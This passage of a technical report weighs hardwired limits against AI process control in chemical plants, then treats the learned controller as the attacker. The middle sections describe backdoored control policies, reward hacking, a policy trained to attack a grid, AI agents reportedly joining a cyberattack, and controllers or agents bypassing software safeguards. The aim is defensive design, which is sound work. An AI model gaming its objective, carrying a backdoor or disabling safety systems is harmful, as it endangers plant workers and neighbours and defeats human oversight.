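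*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) similarly finds that researchers report how accurately a model predicts but rarely measure the energy it saves. Energy savings of 5 to 20% look plausible where the old control was poor. ENEOS chose its tower because conventional control had not solved the problem, so a plant whose controls already work well should expect smaller savings.

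### The last bar

The savings from AI control sometimes come from operating further from a limit. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports a saving of about 4% from running a simulated factory's compressed air supply at lower pressure, so the system's 8 bar ceiling cost nothing. A ceiling costs money when the most profitable pressure is above it, for example because a reaction goes faster at higher pressure.

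Suppose the steam vessel, designed for 10 bar, produces more at higher pressure. Its relief valve opens at 10 bar, but the vessel cannot run at 9.9 because it needs a margin to keep the valve shut in ordinary running. This operating margin is the difference between the set pressure and the highest normal pressure. AIChE gives 90% of the vessel's limit as the typical maximum operating pressure, which is 9 bar here. A spring-loaded valve leaks before it opens, so an optimiser that held the vessel at 9.5 bar would probably lose steam through the valve all year.

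A pilot-operated valve can let the vessel use most of the last bar below the set point. The vessel's own pressure acts on top of the main valve's piston and holds it shut, and a small pilot valve releases that pressure at the set point. The closing force grows as the vessel's pressure rises, so the main valve stays tight until just before it opens. Melcher (2008), in *How to Avoid PRV Performance Problems*, gives 10% as the typical gap between operating pressure and set point for a safety relief valve, and 2% as the smallest for a pilot-operated one. With a 2% gap, the steam vessel could run at up to 9.8 bar.

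A pilot-operated valve can still pass the three-part test for a non-programmable device because, as Emerson's *Pressure Relief Valve Engineering Handbook* explains, it draws all its power from the process fluid. But residue can plug the thin line through which the pilot senses pressure. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, recommends these valves for clean fluids within their temperature limits.

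Better control can also recover margin without changing the hardware. Suppose the steam vessel's pressure varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 bar, and engineers keep the setpoint three standard deviations below the 9 bar ceiling, at 7.8 bar. A learned controller that halves that deviation lets them raise the setpoint to 8.4 bar.

Software-based protection also takes up margin. On the steam vessel, the alarm sounds at 7 bar and the programmable trip acts at 8, so the plant would have to raise both settings before the relief valve became the limit.

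With instrumented pressure protection, the plant could in principle use the last bar, since the pressure vessel code would then allow the vessel to run at up to its full 10 bar. Henry expects such systems to cost more to buy and test than a standard relief valve, and expects plants to use them mainly where a valve is impractical or unreliable.

### Purchase, tests and false trips

Melcher estimates that the purchase price may be only about 20% of what a relief valve costs over its life, which can be 30 years. On that basis, a $10,000 valve costs $50,000 in all, or less than $1,700 a year over 30 years.

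Stopping production to test a relief valve can cost far more than the valve. According to Emerson's handbook, the American inspection code recommends testing valves every year on steam vessels and smaller boilers, every three years on boilers above 400 psi, and at intervals based on the valve's history on most process vessels. If a plant has to stop for one day a year and a day's output earns $100,000, the lost production costs 60 times as much as the valve. Plants can avoid most of this loss by mounting two relief valves on a changeover valve that always leaves one connected. Melcher also mentions devices that test a valve in place while the plant runs.

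Spurious trips are the main running cost of a hardwired interlock. If the steam vessel's single pressure switch trips falsely once in ten years and each stop costs $300,000, the average cost is $30,000 a year. Three switches and a few relays can vote two out of three without any software, but the benefit depends on how quickly staff notice the first faulty switch. If they check the switches only once a year, two faulty switches will cause a false stop about once in 40 years. If a lamp shows the first fault and staff repair it within a day, such stops will be thousands of years apart on average, and shared faults such as a lost power supply will become the main cause of false stops.

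An optimiser can also cause genuine trips by running too close to the limit. If the pressure has a standard deviation of 0.4 bar around a setpoint of 8.4 bar, a 9 bar interlock would be only 1.5 standard deviations away, and ordinary disturbances would keep stopping the plant.

A fixed trip point also has to suit every product the plant makes. Suppose a reactor makes one product that decomposes at 200°C and another that is safe to 250°C and reacts best at 220°C. A single trip at 180°C protects both, but it keeps the second product at least 40°C below its best temperature. A programmable trip could change with the recipe, but an attacker could change it too. The plant could instead install two fixed circuits, one set at 180°C and the other at 230°C, and have staff select between them with a hand switch at the reactor. The switch has to physically disconnect a circuit, which the key on the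 Triconex controllers does not do, and staff need a second check that nobody has left it in the wrong position.

### When the limit pays for itself

Suppose AI control earns a plant $2 million a year, a fixed limit forfeits $0.5 million of that, and the accident the limit prevents would cost $1 billion. As with the turbine's protection, the limit pays for itself if

yearly chance of the accident without the limit > yearly cost of the limit ÷ cost of the accident

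which here is $0.5 million ÷ $1 billion, or 1 in 2,000. The $2 million does not affect the answer, because the plant earns the other $1.5 million either way. The chance on the left should include every route to the accident that the limit blocks, so it covers a learned controller's mistakes as well as attacks.

Adding the other costs changes the threshold only a little. If upkeep costs $50,000 a year, spurious trips cost $100,000 and the device fails on 1.9% of demands, the limit pays above about 1 in 1,500. The likelihood of an attack is far more uncertain than that:

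| Yearly chance of a successful attack | Average yearly loss avoided | Net yearly value of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | +$9.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | +$0.5 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $0.5 million | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 million | −$0.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.01 million | −$0.49 million |

In this example, an unnecessary hardwired limit costs the plant at most $0.5 million a year, while leaving out a limit could cost an average of $9.5 million a year more than it saves if the yearly chance of an attack is as high as 1 in 100.

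Experience is unlikely to show which row is right. To show with 95% confidence that a plant's chance of a successful attack is below 1 in 2,000 a year, an industry would need about 6,000 plant-years without one. A thousand similar plants would take six years to collect that record, and attackers' tools would change in the meantime.

Expert judgement is of limited help. Suppose managers are 90% sure that the chance is 1 in 100,000. If they put the other 10% on a chance of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 9,000 and the limit is not worth its cost. If they put it on a chance of 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000 and the limit is worth its cost. The decision then depends on a case that the managers think unlikely and know little about.

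This is a good reason for CCE to rank events by consequence, but managers cannot work out from the ranking how much profit to give up. With a break-even figure, they only have to judge whether the probability of the accident is clearly above or below 1 in 2,000.

The company's owners may also face a higher threshold than everyone else. If the company is worth $300 million, its owners cannot lose more than that, so the limit is worth its cost to them only at probabilities above 1 in 600. Neighbours, insurers and taxpayers would bear the rest of the $1 billion loss. Regulators therefore have a strong reason not to let the plant decide based on its own budget when an accident could harm people outside the site.

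### Making the limit cheaper

Engineers can often recover profit by moving a fixed limit closer to the pressure the equipment can bear. Melcher describes a South American power plant where a feed pump normally ran at 483 psi and the relief valve beside it opened at 505, a gap of less than 5%, so the valve could have fluttered in normal running. The equipment could withstand 632 psi, so engineers raised the set pressure to that figure, which widened the gap to 24%. At another point the system ran at 445 psi and the set pressure could not exceed 459, so they fitted a pilot-operated valve.

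A hardwired interlock also needs room for the pressure to keep rising while it acts:

highest trip point = equipment limit − (rate of rise × time to act) − error of the switch

If the steam vessel's pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a second, the steam valve takes five seconds to close, and the switch is accurate to 0.2 bar, the highest trip point that keeps the pressure within 10 bar is 9.3 bar. A valve that closes in two seconds raises it to 9.6 bar. The rate of rise must come from the worst case used to size the relief valve.

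A company can also save money by reserving fixed limits for its worst events. Suppose the $0.5 million comes from five limits that cost $100,000 a year each. One prevents the billion-dollar accident and pays for itself if the yearly chance of that accident is above 1 in 10,000. The other four each prevent $5 million of equipment damage and pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of that damage is above 1 in 50. Dropping those four recovers $400,000 a year, and the plant can protect that equipment with programmable trips. This works only if the hazard study has found everything those four failures could lead to.

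A stronger vessel raises the pressure limit. The steel has to be thicker roughly in proportion to the pressure, so a vessel built for 12 bar needs about 20% more steel than one built for 10 bar. With its relief valve set at 12 bar, it could run at up to 10.8 bar. If the extra steel costs $200,000 on a new vessel, a gain of $0.5 million a year repays it in about five months. Replacing an existing vessel might cost $5 million, including lost production, and take ten years to repay. Everything connected to the vessel also has to withstand 12 bar, and if the stronger vessel bursts, it releases more energy.

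Software limits set tighter than the fixed ones can reduce shutdowns. At the German research factory, the old rule-based control takes over whenever a heat store's temperature leaves its permitted range, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature returns. ENEOS also keeps its controller within rule-based limits, and operators can switch the controller off. On the steam vessel, a software ceiling of 8.7 bar, below a hardwired trip at 9.3 bar, would turn many of a learned controller's errors into small corrections. Engineers could adjust that ceiling for each product. An attacker could remove it, but the hardwired trip would still act.

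### The operator and the safety engineer

An operator can fairly object that a fixed limit costs money every year, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen. Every spurious trip also leads to a restart, and start-ups are dangerous, as the Texas City explosion showed. The plant might prevent more harm by spending the same money on inspecting corroded pipes.

The best-documented gains from AI control in chemical plants did not require removing protection. Sakura said of the ENEOS tower that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", and its alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the safety and interlock functions there also remained intact. Neither ENEOS nor Aramco has given a figure for savings lost to those interlocks, so there is little evidence that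 a plant has to choose between AI control and fixed protection. Any profit a plant seems to forgo may also not be real if the estimate comes from a simulation like the one for the German factory.

The operator has the better argument when only equipment is at risk, but the safety engineer does when people could die, because the company would then be risking other people's lives for its own profit.

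A plant can measure part of the disputed cost by recording how often the optimiser holds the process at the limit. The $0.5 million figure assumes that the last bar is worth about $57 an hour all year. If the optimiser reaches the limit for only 400 hours a year, the limit costs about $23,000 a year and pays for itself if the annual chance of the accident is above about 1 in 43,000.

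## What if the learned controller itself is treated as the attacker?

ENEOS and Aramco kept their alarms and interlocks when they let learned controllers move valves. Engineers often design such safeguards for one fault at a time, such as a stuck valve or a stopped pump. A learned controller can move several valves at once, so one bad policy can produce combinations that the hazard study did not cover. One way to find them is to run CCE treating the controller as the attacker.

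### How well the assumptions fit

CCE assumes an adversary with access, knowledge and resources. A learned controller has access to the actuators because the owner connected it to them, and training has given it limited knowledge of how the process responds. It has no engineers, stolen passwords or hacking tools, so CCE overstates what it can do. The assumptions better fit a language model that can use software tools, especially one with access to the engineering workstation.

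Freeman and colleagues rank events by impact, regardless of the adversary's intent, so the same analysis works whether someone has tampered with a policy or the policy is merely wrong.

Lampe and Gold describe three ways to attack a control loop: falsify its inputs, rewrite its algorithm or change its output commands. With a learned controller, an attacker can rewrite the algorithm by altering the training data or the policy's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The controller can also issue harmful commands without an intruder, because its objective is badly specified, the plant enters conditions unlike those in training, or the policy steers towards harm that nobody asked for.

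### The evidence for each kind of failure

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and more of it concerns power grids than chemical plants.

The clearest numbers are for falsified inputs. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller to keep voltages within limits on a simulated local grid by setting inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries once an hour. With accurate readings, it allowed 650 voltage violations over about 1,200 simulated hours. They then simulated an attacker who knew the controller's internals and could shift each voltage reading by up to a tenth of its normal value. Violations rose more than eightfold, to 5,437. They included such attacks in training and report that the retrained controller kept voltages stable in simulation. This helps against falsifications of the size used in training,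 but an attacker who controls the sensors can choose larger ones.

An attacker may not need to know the controller's internals. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) describes an attack that requires only querying the controller and observing the grid's state. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that even random attacks could cut performance by more than 70%, and that attacks developed against one controller also worked on others. Keeping the code secret is therefore a weak defence. Chemical plants also depend on untampered measurements, and *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that data-driven control increases that dependence.

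Tampering with training can leave a backdoor, a hidden response that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears in the inputs. *UNIDOOR* (2025) planted backdoors in policies for toy control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. On one task, the policy averaged a score of 238 while the backdoor was dormant and −859 once it was active, far worse than moving at random. That policy would have passed ordinary acceptance tests. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated a backdoor on a small physical robot, but notes that most experiments use video games or simplified settings where the attacker controls everything the policy observes.

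The work closest to a real plant, *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), puts backdoors into models that forecast the output of solar panels and similar sources. Grid operators use such forecasts to decide how to run the network, and the attack chooses false forecasts for the operating losses they would cause. In one comparison, it distorted the forecast less than an older method did but caused larger operating losses. A plant that checks only a forecast's average accuracy could miss such an attack. Tampering can also continue after installation if the controller keeps learning. In *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (2023), simulated attackers manipulated a program that learns how customers respond to requests to change their electricity use. The resulting swings in demand were sudden enough that they could trip the protective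 relays on a university's small grid. The attack needed many such requests, which gave defenders more chances to notice it.

A badly specified objective can do harm even if nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Either the score itself is flawed, or the score is reasonable but the training environment has a gap. Suppose a reactor's simulator includes the relief valve but no penalty for opening it. Training may then produce a policy that cools the reactor every day by boiling solvent off through that valve.

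Chung and Zhang's results show that a controller's score can be a poor measure of safety. Their controller's score combined voltage errors, power losses and wear on equipment. A weaker attack caused 3,000 violations and a score of −23.34, while a stronger one caused 5,437 violations but a better score of −19.96. Some of those violations may have been small, but anyone who watched only the score would have wrongly judged the weaker attack to be more harmful.

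There is less evidence on unfamiliar conditions. The learned controller at the German research factory did worse on the real equipment than in simulation. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) put a conventional control loop inside a learned policy for a simulated stirred reactor and found that this helped the policy handle disturbances it could not observe during training. That is encouraging, but the test covered only disturbances the researchers had thought of.

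The nearest example of deliberate misbehaviour is a program that researchers trained to attack. In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022), it disrupted voltages on a simulated grid using only the small generators and similar devices it controlled. It found the step size of the grid's voltage control scheme and made its devices oscillate, which made the well-behaved devices oscillate too. None of these studies shows a narrow controller turning malicious without being trained to. General AI agents have gone further. According to the evaluation group METR, about 700 agents in an OpenAI cyber test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A network that outputs valve positions once a minute has no tools comparable to those agents'.

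### The four phases on the cooled reactor

The high-consequence event is a burst vessel. In the second phase, the team lists every actuator the learned controller can move, including any its computer can write to by accident.

The third phase changes most. Freeman and colleagues build each attack from access, actions, timing and triggering. The owner has already given the policy access, so firewalls, passwords and intrusion alarms don't count as protection against a bad policy. Separation still counts where it keeps the policy from reaching an actuator or the safety controllers. The attack also needs no planted code to trigger it. Freeman and colleagues describe "state triggers", which start an attack when the process reaches a chosen state. A policy's output always depends on the state of the process, so an unusual set of readings can have the same effect.

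| Actuator | Worst command | Fixed device that limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water valve | Shut | Mechanical stop that keeps it partly open | Less cooling than the batch may need |
| Feed pump | Full speed | Smaller pump, and a switch that cuts the feed when the batch is too cold to react | Feed already in the vessel |
| Steam valve | Fully open | Orifice plate in the steam line | Slow heating |
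| Vent valve | Shut | Relief valve | The release itself |
| Stirrer | Stop, then restart | Relay that powers the feed pump only while the stirrer turns | Feed that had not reacted before the stop |
| Outlet valve | Open in mid-reaction | None | Hot, half-reacted liquid in the next tank |

Six actuators with two extreme positions each give 64 combinations, whereas a study of single faults would look at 12. Invented but plausible figures show why the combinations matter. The reaction normally gives off 500 kilowatts, and warming the batch by 1°C takes 20 megajoules. If the cooling water stops and nothing else changes, the batch warms by 1.5°C a minute. If the controller also doubles the feed and opens the steam valve, the batch warms by 4.2°C a minute, because the extra feed adds 500 kilowatts if it reacts as it arrives and the steam adds another 400.

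The relief valve must release the same heat as vapour. If each kilogram of vapour removes 0.4 megajoules, the valve must pass 1.25 kilograms a second for the single fault and 3.5 for the combination. A valve that passes 2 kilograms a second protects the reactor against a failed water pump but not against the worst policy.

The controller may also reach the worst state through several commands that each look ordinary, and no single set of valve positions would reveal the danger. If it fully opens the cooling water, the batch becomes too cold to react, but the feed keeps arriving. An hour of feed at double the normal rate adds enough unreacted material to heat the batch by about 180°C when it reacts. If the controller then shuts the water and opens the steam valve, the stored material reacts much faster than the pump could have supplied it.

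A team can search for such sequences by training a second policy in the simulator to cause the accident, as the grid researchers did. The search can find bad sequences but cannot prove that no worse one exists, and it misses whatever the simulator leaves out. To set an upper limit on the accident's severity, the team has to add up the heat and material that the equipment can deliver.

In the fourth phase the team reduces those quantities. A feed pump that can deliver only 1.2 times the normal rate caps the reaction at 600 kilowatts, as long as the feed reacts as it arrives. An orifice plate cuts the steam to 100 kilowatts. If the cooling water is shut off, the relief valve has to pass 1.75 kilograms a second, within its capacity of 2. The plate slows production, because warming a fresh batch by 60°C takes 200 minutes instead of 50.

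Even with these limits, an hour of stored feed from the smaller pump could heat the batch by 108°C. A hardwired low-temperature switch would limit the rise to 18°C if it stopped the feed before more than ten minutes' worth built up. The outlet valve still has no fixed device, so the team could disconnect it from the controller and have an operator open it by hand.

### What the guarantee covers

For a variable with a sound device, the result is

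for every policy, chance that the variable passes its bound on one demand ≤ *p*

where *p* is the device's probability of failure on demand. "Every policy" includes one that an attacker wrote, so nobody has to inspect the weights or understand the training. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The device can handle the worst state that the controller's actuators can produce, including sequences.
2. The controller cannot change, block or bypass the device, directly or through another computer.
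3. Nothing links the timing of demands to the device's hidden failures.
4. The device measures the variable that causes the harm.

Protective layers other than the relief valve can be relied on only if the controller cannot reach them. Suppose a policy stops the cooling water once in 100 years and the operators don't notice. If the policy's computer has no route to the safety controllers, the safety system and the relief valve each keep their illustrative failure probability of 0.01, and the vessel bursts about once in a million years. A general agent with access to the engineering workstation could also disable the safety system, and the vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years. The risk from a narrow policy with tampered weights is somewhere in between, because whoever altered the weights may also have reached other computers.

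### More demands, at worse moments

A formula for one demand does not account for how often demands arrive. Running closer to the limits can make them more frequent, and a faulty policy could keep triggering the relief valve all day. Bursts cannot outnumber valve failures, though, so at 0.004 failures a year even constant demands cause at most about one burst in 250 years. That guarantee is far too weak for a reactor that could kill people. It is also optimistic, because it assumes that opening the valve repeatedly does not damage it.

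The plant can disconnect the learned controller after the first demand. Whenever a hardwired trip acts, a latching relay can switch the valve wiring to a conventional controller and hold it there until someone resets the relay by hand. The learned controller can then cause at most one demand per reset. Staff have to investigate before each reset, because frequent resets would still raise the burst rate.

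Demands can also coincide with failures without anyone planning it. Suppose a controller on the steam vessel keeps learning while it runs, and its score falls with every trip. If the 9 bar pressure switch sticks, running above 9 bar no longer lowers the score, so further training can move the vessel into that range, where only the relief valve still protects it. Owners can prevent this by freezing the weights between reviewed updates and by fitting an independent alarm that sounds if the pressure passes 9 bar without a trip.

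Training under protection can have a similar effect. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained simulated robots with a safety filter that corrected dangerous moves. Policies that had relied on the filter alone during training performed well with it running and much worse without it. A plant policy trained in a simulator whose interlocks always work may likewise depend on them.

A learned model could also weaken protection through maintenance. A plant may use the same AI supplier to predict when equipment needs attention, and a model rewarded for cutting maintenance costs may recommend testing relief valves every ten years instead of five. The longer interval doubles the valves' probability of failure on demand. Test intervals for fixed devices should come from inspection rules and the plant's own test records, whatever the model recommends.

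People can also undo the guarantee. An optimiser that causes a spurious-looking trip every week gives staff a reason to bridge the pressure switch with a wire, as maintenance crews already do on plants without AI. More frequent trips are therefore a reason to move the optimiser's setpoint, and a plant should require separate approval to bypass the switch.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A policy trained to save steam is very unlikely to chill the reactor, fill it with feed and then heat it. But protecting against that sequence may require a larger vent, slower heating and an extra interlock.

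The worst case is far too gloomy as a forecast. ENEOS reported more than four years without problems caused by its model. But from zero problems in four years, we can be 95% confident only that they happen less often than about 0.75 times a year (3 ÷ 4). The record also covers only one policy on one tower, and it becomes less relevant when the weights or the plant change. Nobody has enough operating experience to support a claim of one accident in 100,000 years, so a plant that needs such a claim has to base it on something other than the policy's record.

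The worst case works better as a design load, and engineers can apply it selectively. They can size the equipment so that the reactor won't burst under any policy. For a spoiled batch, they can estimate how often the controller makes mistakes and accept software limits. The calculation may also show that the worst case is mild. If the steam line is too small for any valve position to bring the vessel to 10 bar, the plant needs no further device against overpressure from steam.

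A more serious objection is that some variables have no protective device. Software that can no longer raise the pressure may increase output by changing the temperature, cycling faster or using a leaner mixture, and some of the resulting harms have no limit that a fixed device could enforce. For each actuator, a team has to ask what damage the controller could do with it while every protected variable stays in bounds. If that damage could be serious, taking the actuator away from the controller is often cheaper than inventing a device.

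### Safeguards made of software

Software can limit variables that no spring or switch can handle. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully check with a simple one that engineers can check. A third piece of software monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

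The unmodified equipment can heat the cooled reactor by at most 0.07°C a second. If the simple controller needs 60 seconds to restore cooling, it has to take over at least 4.2°C below the temperature limit. Within its assumptions, Simplex gives a guarantee much like the relief valve's, because the guarantee holds whatever the complex controller outputs. Simplex can also monitor several variables together, including the amount of unreacted feed if someone can estimate it.

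A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and corrects individual commands:

command sent = the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed

The hard part is working out which commands are safe. The exact method divides each variable's range into steps and checks every combination. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) says that this method does not scale beyond six continuous variables. With 100 steps each, six variables give a trillion combinations. The reactor reaches that limit with its temperature, pressure, level, unreacted feed, jacket temperature and water flow.

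Engineers can instead train a neural network to estimate what is safe. The same work found that such a filter greatly reduced safety violations but had no formal guarantee. Another version had a proof and caused no violations, but it controlled a simulated car and relied on the fact that a stopped car is safe. A reactor is not safe when its cooling has stopped.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned filter that can correct any controller connected to it. Training penalizes the filter by a fixed amount for each violation and by an amount that grows with the square of the correction. The fixed penalty is the same whether a pressure limit is exceeded by 0.1 bar or 3 bar, so engineers would have to check separately how large the remaining violations could be.

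A third approach is to prove properties of the policy. A checking program can sometimes show that, for all readings within a stated range, a particular network never closes the cooling valve below 30% open. The proof covers only that network and those readings, so new weights need a new proof. If a falsified sensor reports a cold reactor, the proof may still hold while the reactor overheats.

All these safeguards fail the three-part test for a non-programmable device. Someone with write access to the computer can change the point at which Simplex takes over, replace the filter, load different weights, or make the software intervene when nothing is wrong. Falsified readings can cause it to act wrongly even if its code is intact. Running the monitor on separate hardware with its own sensors helps a great deal against a narrow policy, which cannot reprogram another computer. The monitor is then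 close to an ordinary safety instrumented system and deserves similar credit. It deserves much less against an attacker or a general agent that can reach its programming tools.

### What official guidance asks for

The most direct official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber agency and partners in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plant control.

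Their advice on other AI is less strict. Owners should limit active control without a human in the loop, define safe operating bounds, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also watch for model drift, the loss of accuracy when a process changes and new data no longer resembles the training data. For systems that only need to read plant data, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no persistent access to it. A read-only predictor has no actuators to list, so most of the third phase does not apply to it.

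A human in the loop is a weaker safeguard when the controller moves valves itself. The agencies acknowledge that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and that false alarms from AI can distract them. Thresholds and fallbacks are sensible, but most plants would implement both in software. The latching relay is one way to build the same fallback without relying on software. The guidance is voluntary.

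Vendors may also add AI that nobody requested, as they have added microprocessors to relays. CISA and its partners note that some control devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. They advise owners to require that suppliers disclose such features and let the operator disable them. For a CCE team, each such device is another possible controller whose actuators belong on the list.

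Standards for functional safety (the reliability of safety systems) are further behind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to design them, and safety functions without AI that protect equipment under AI control. The cooled reactor uses the last arrangement. However, a safety function without AI can still be programmable, so an ordinary safety controller would qualify.

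The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to give fuller guidance. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, is to contain worked examples, but it was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. One useful example would be an AI controller that drives every actuator to its worst position.
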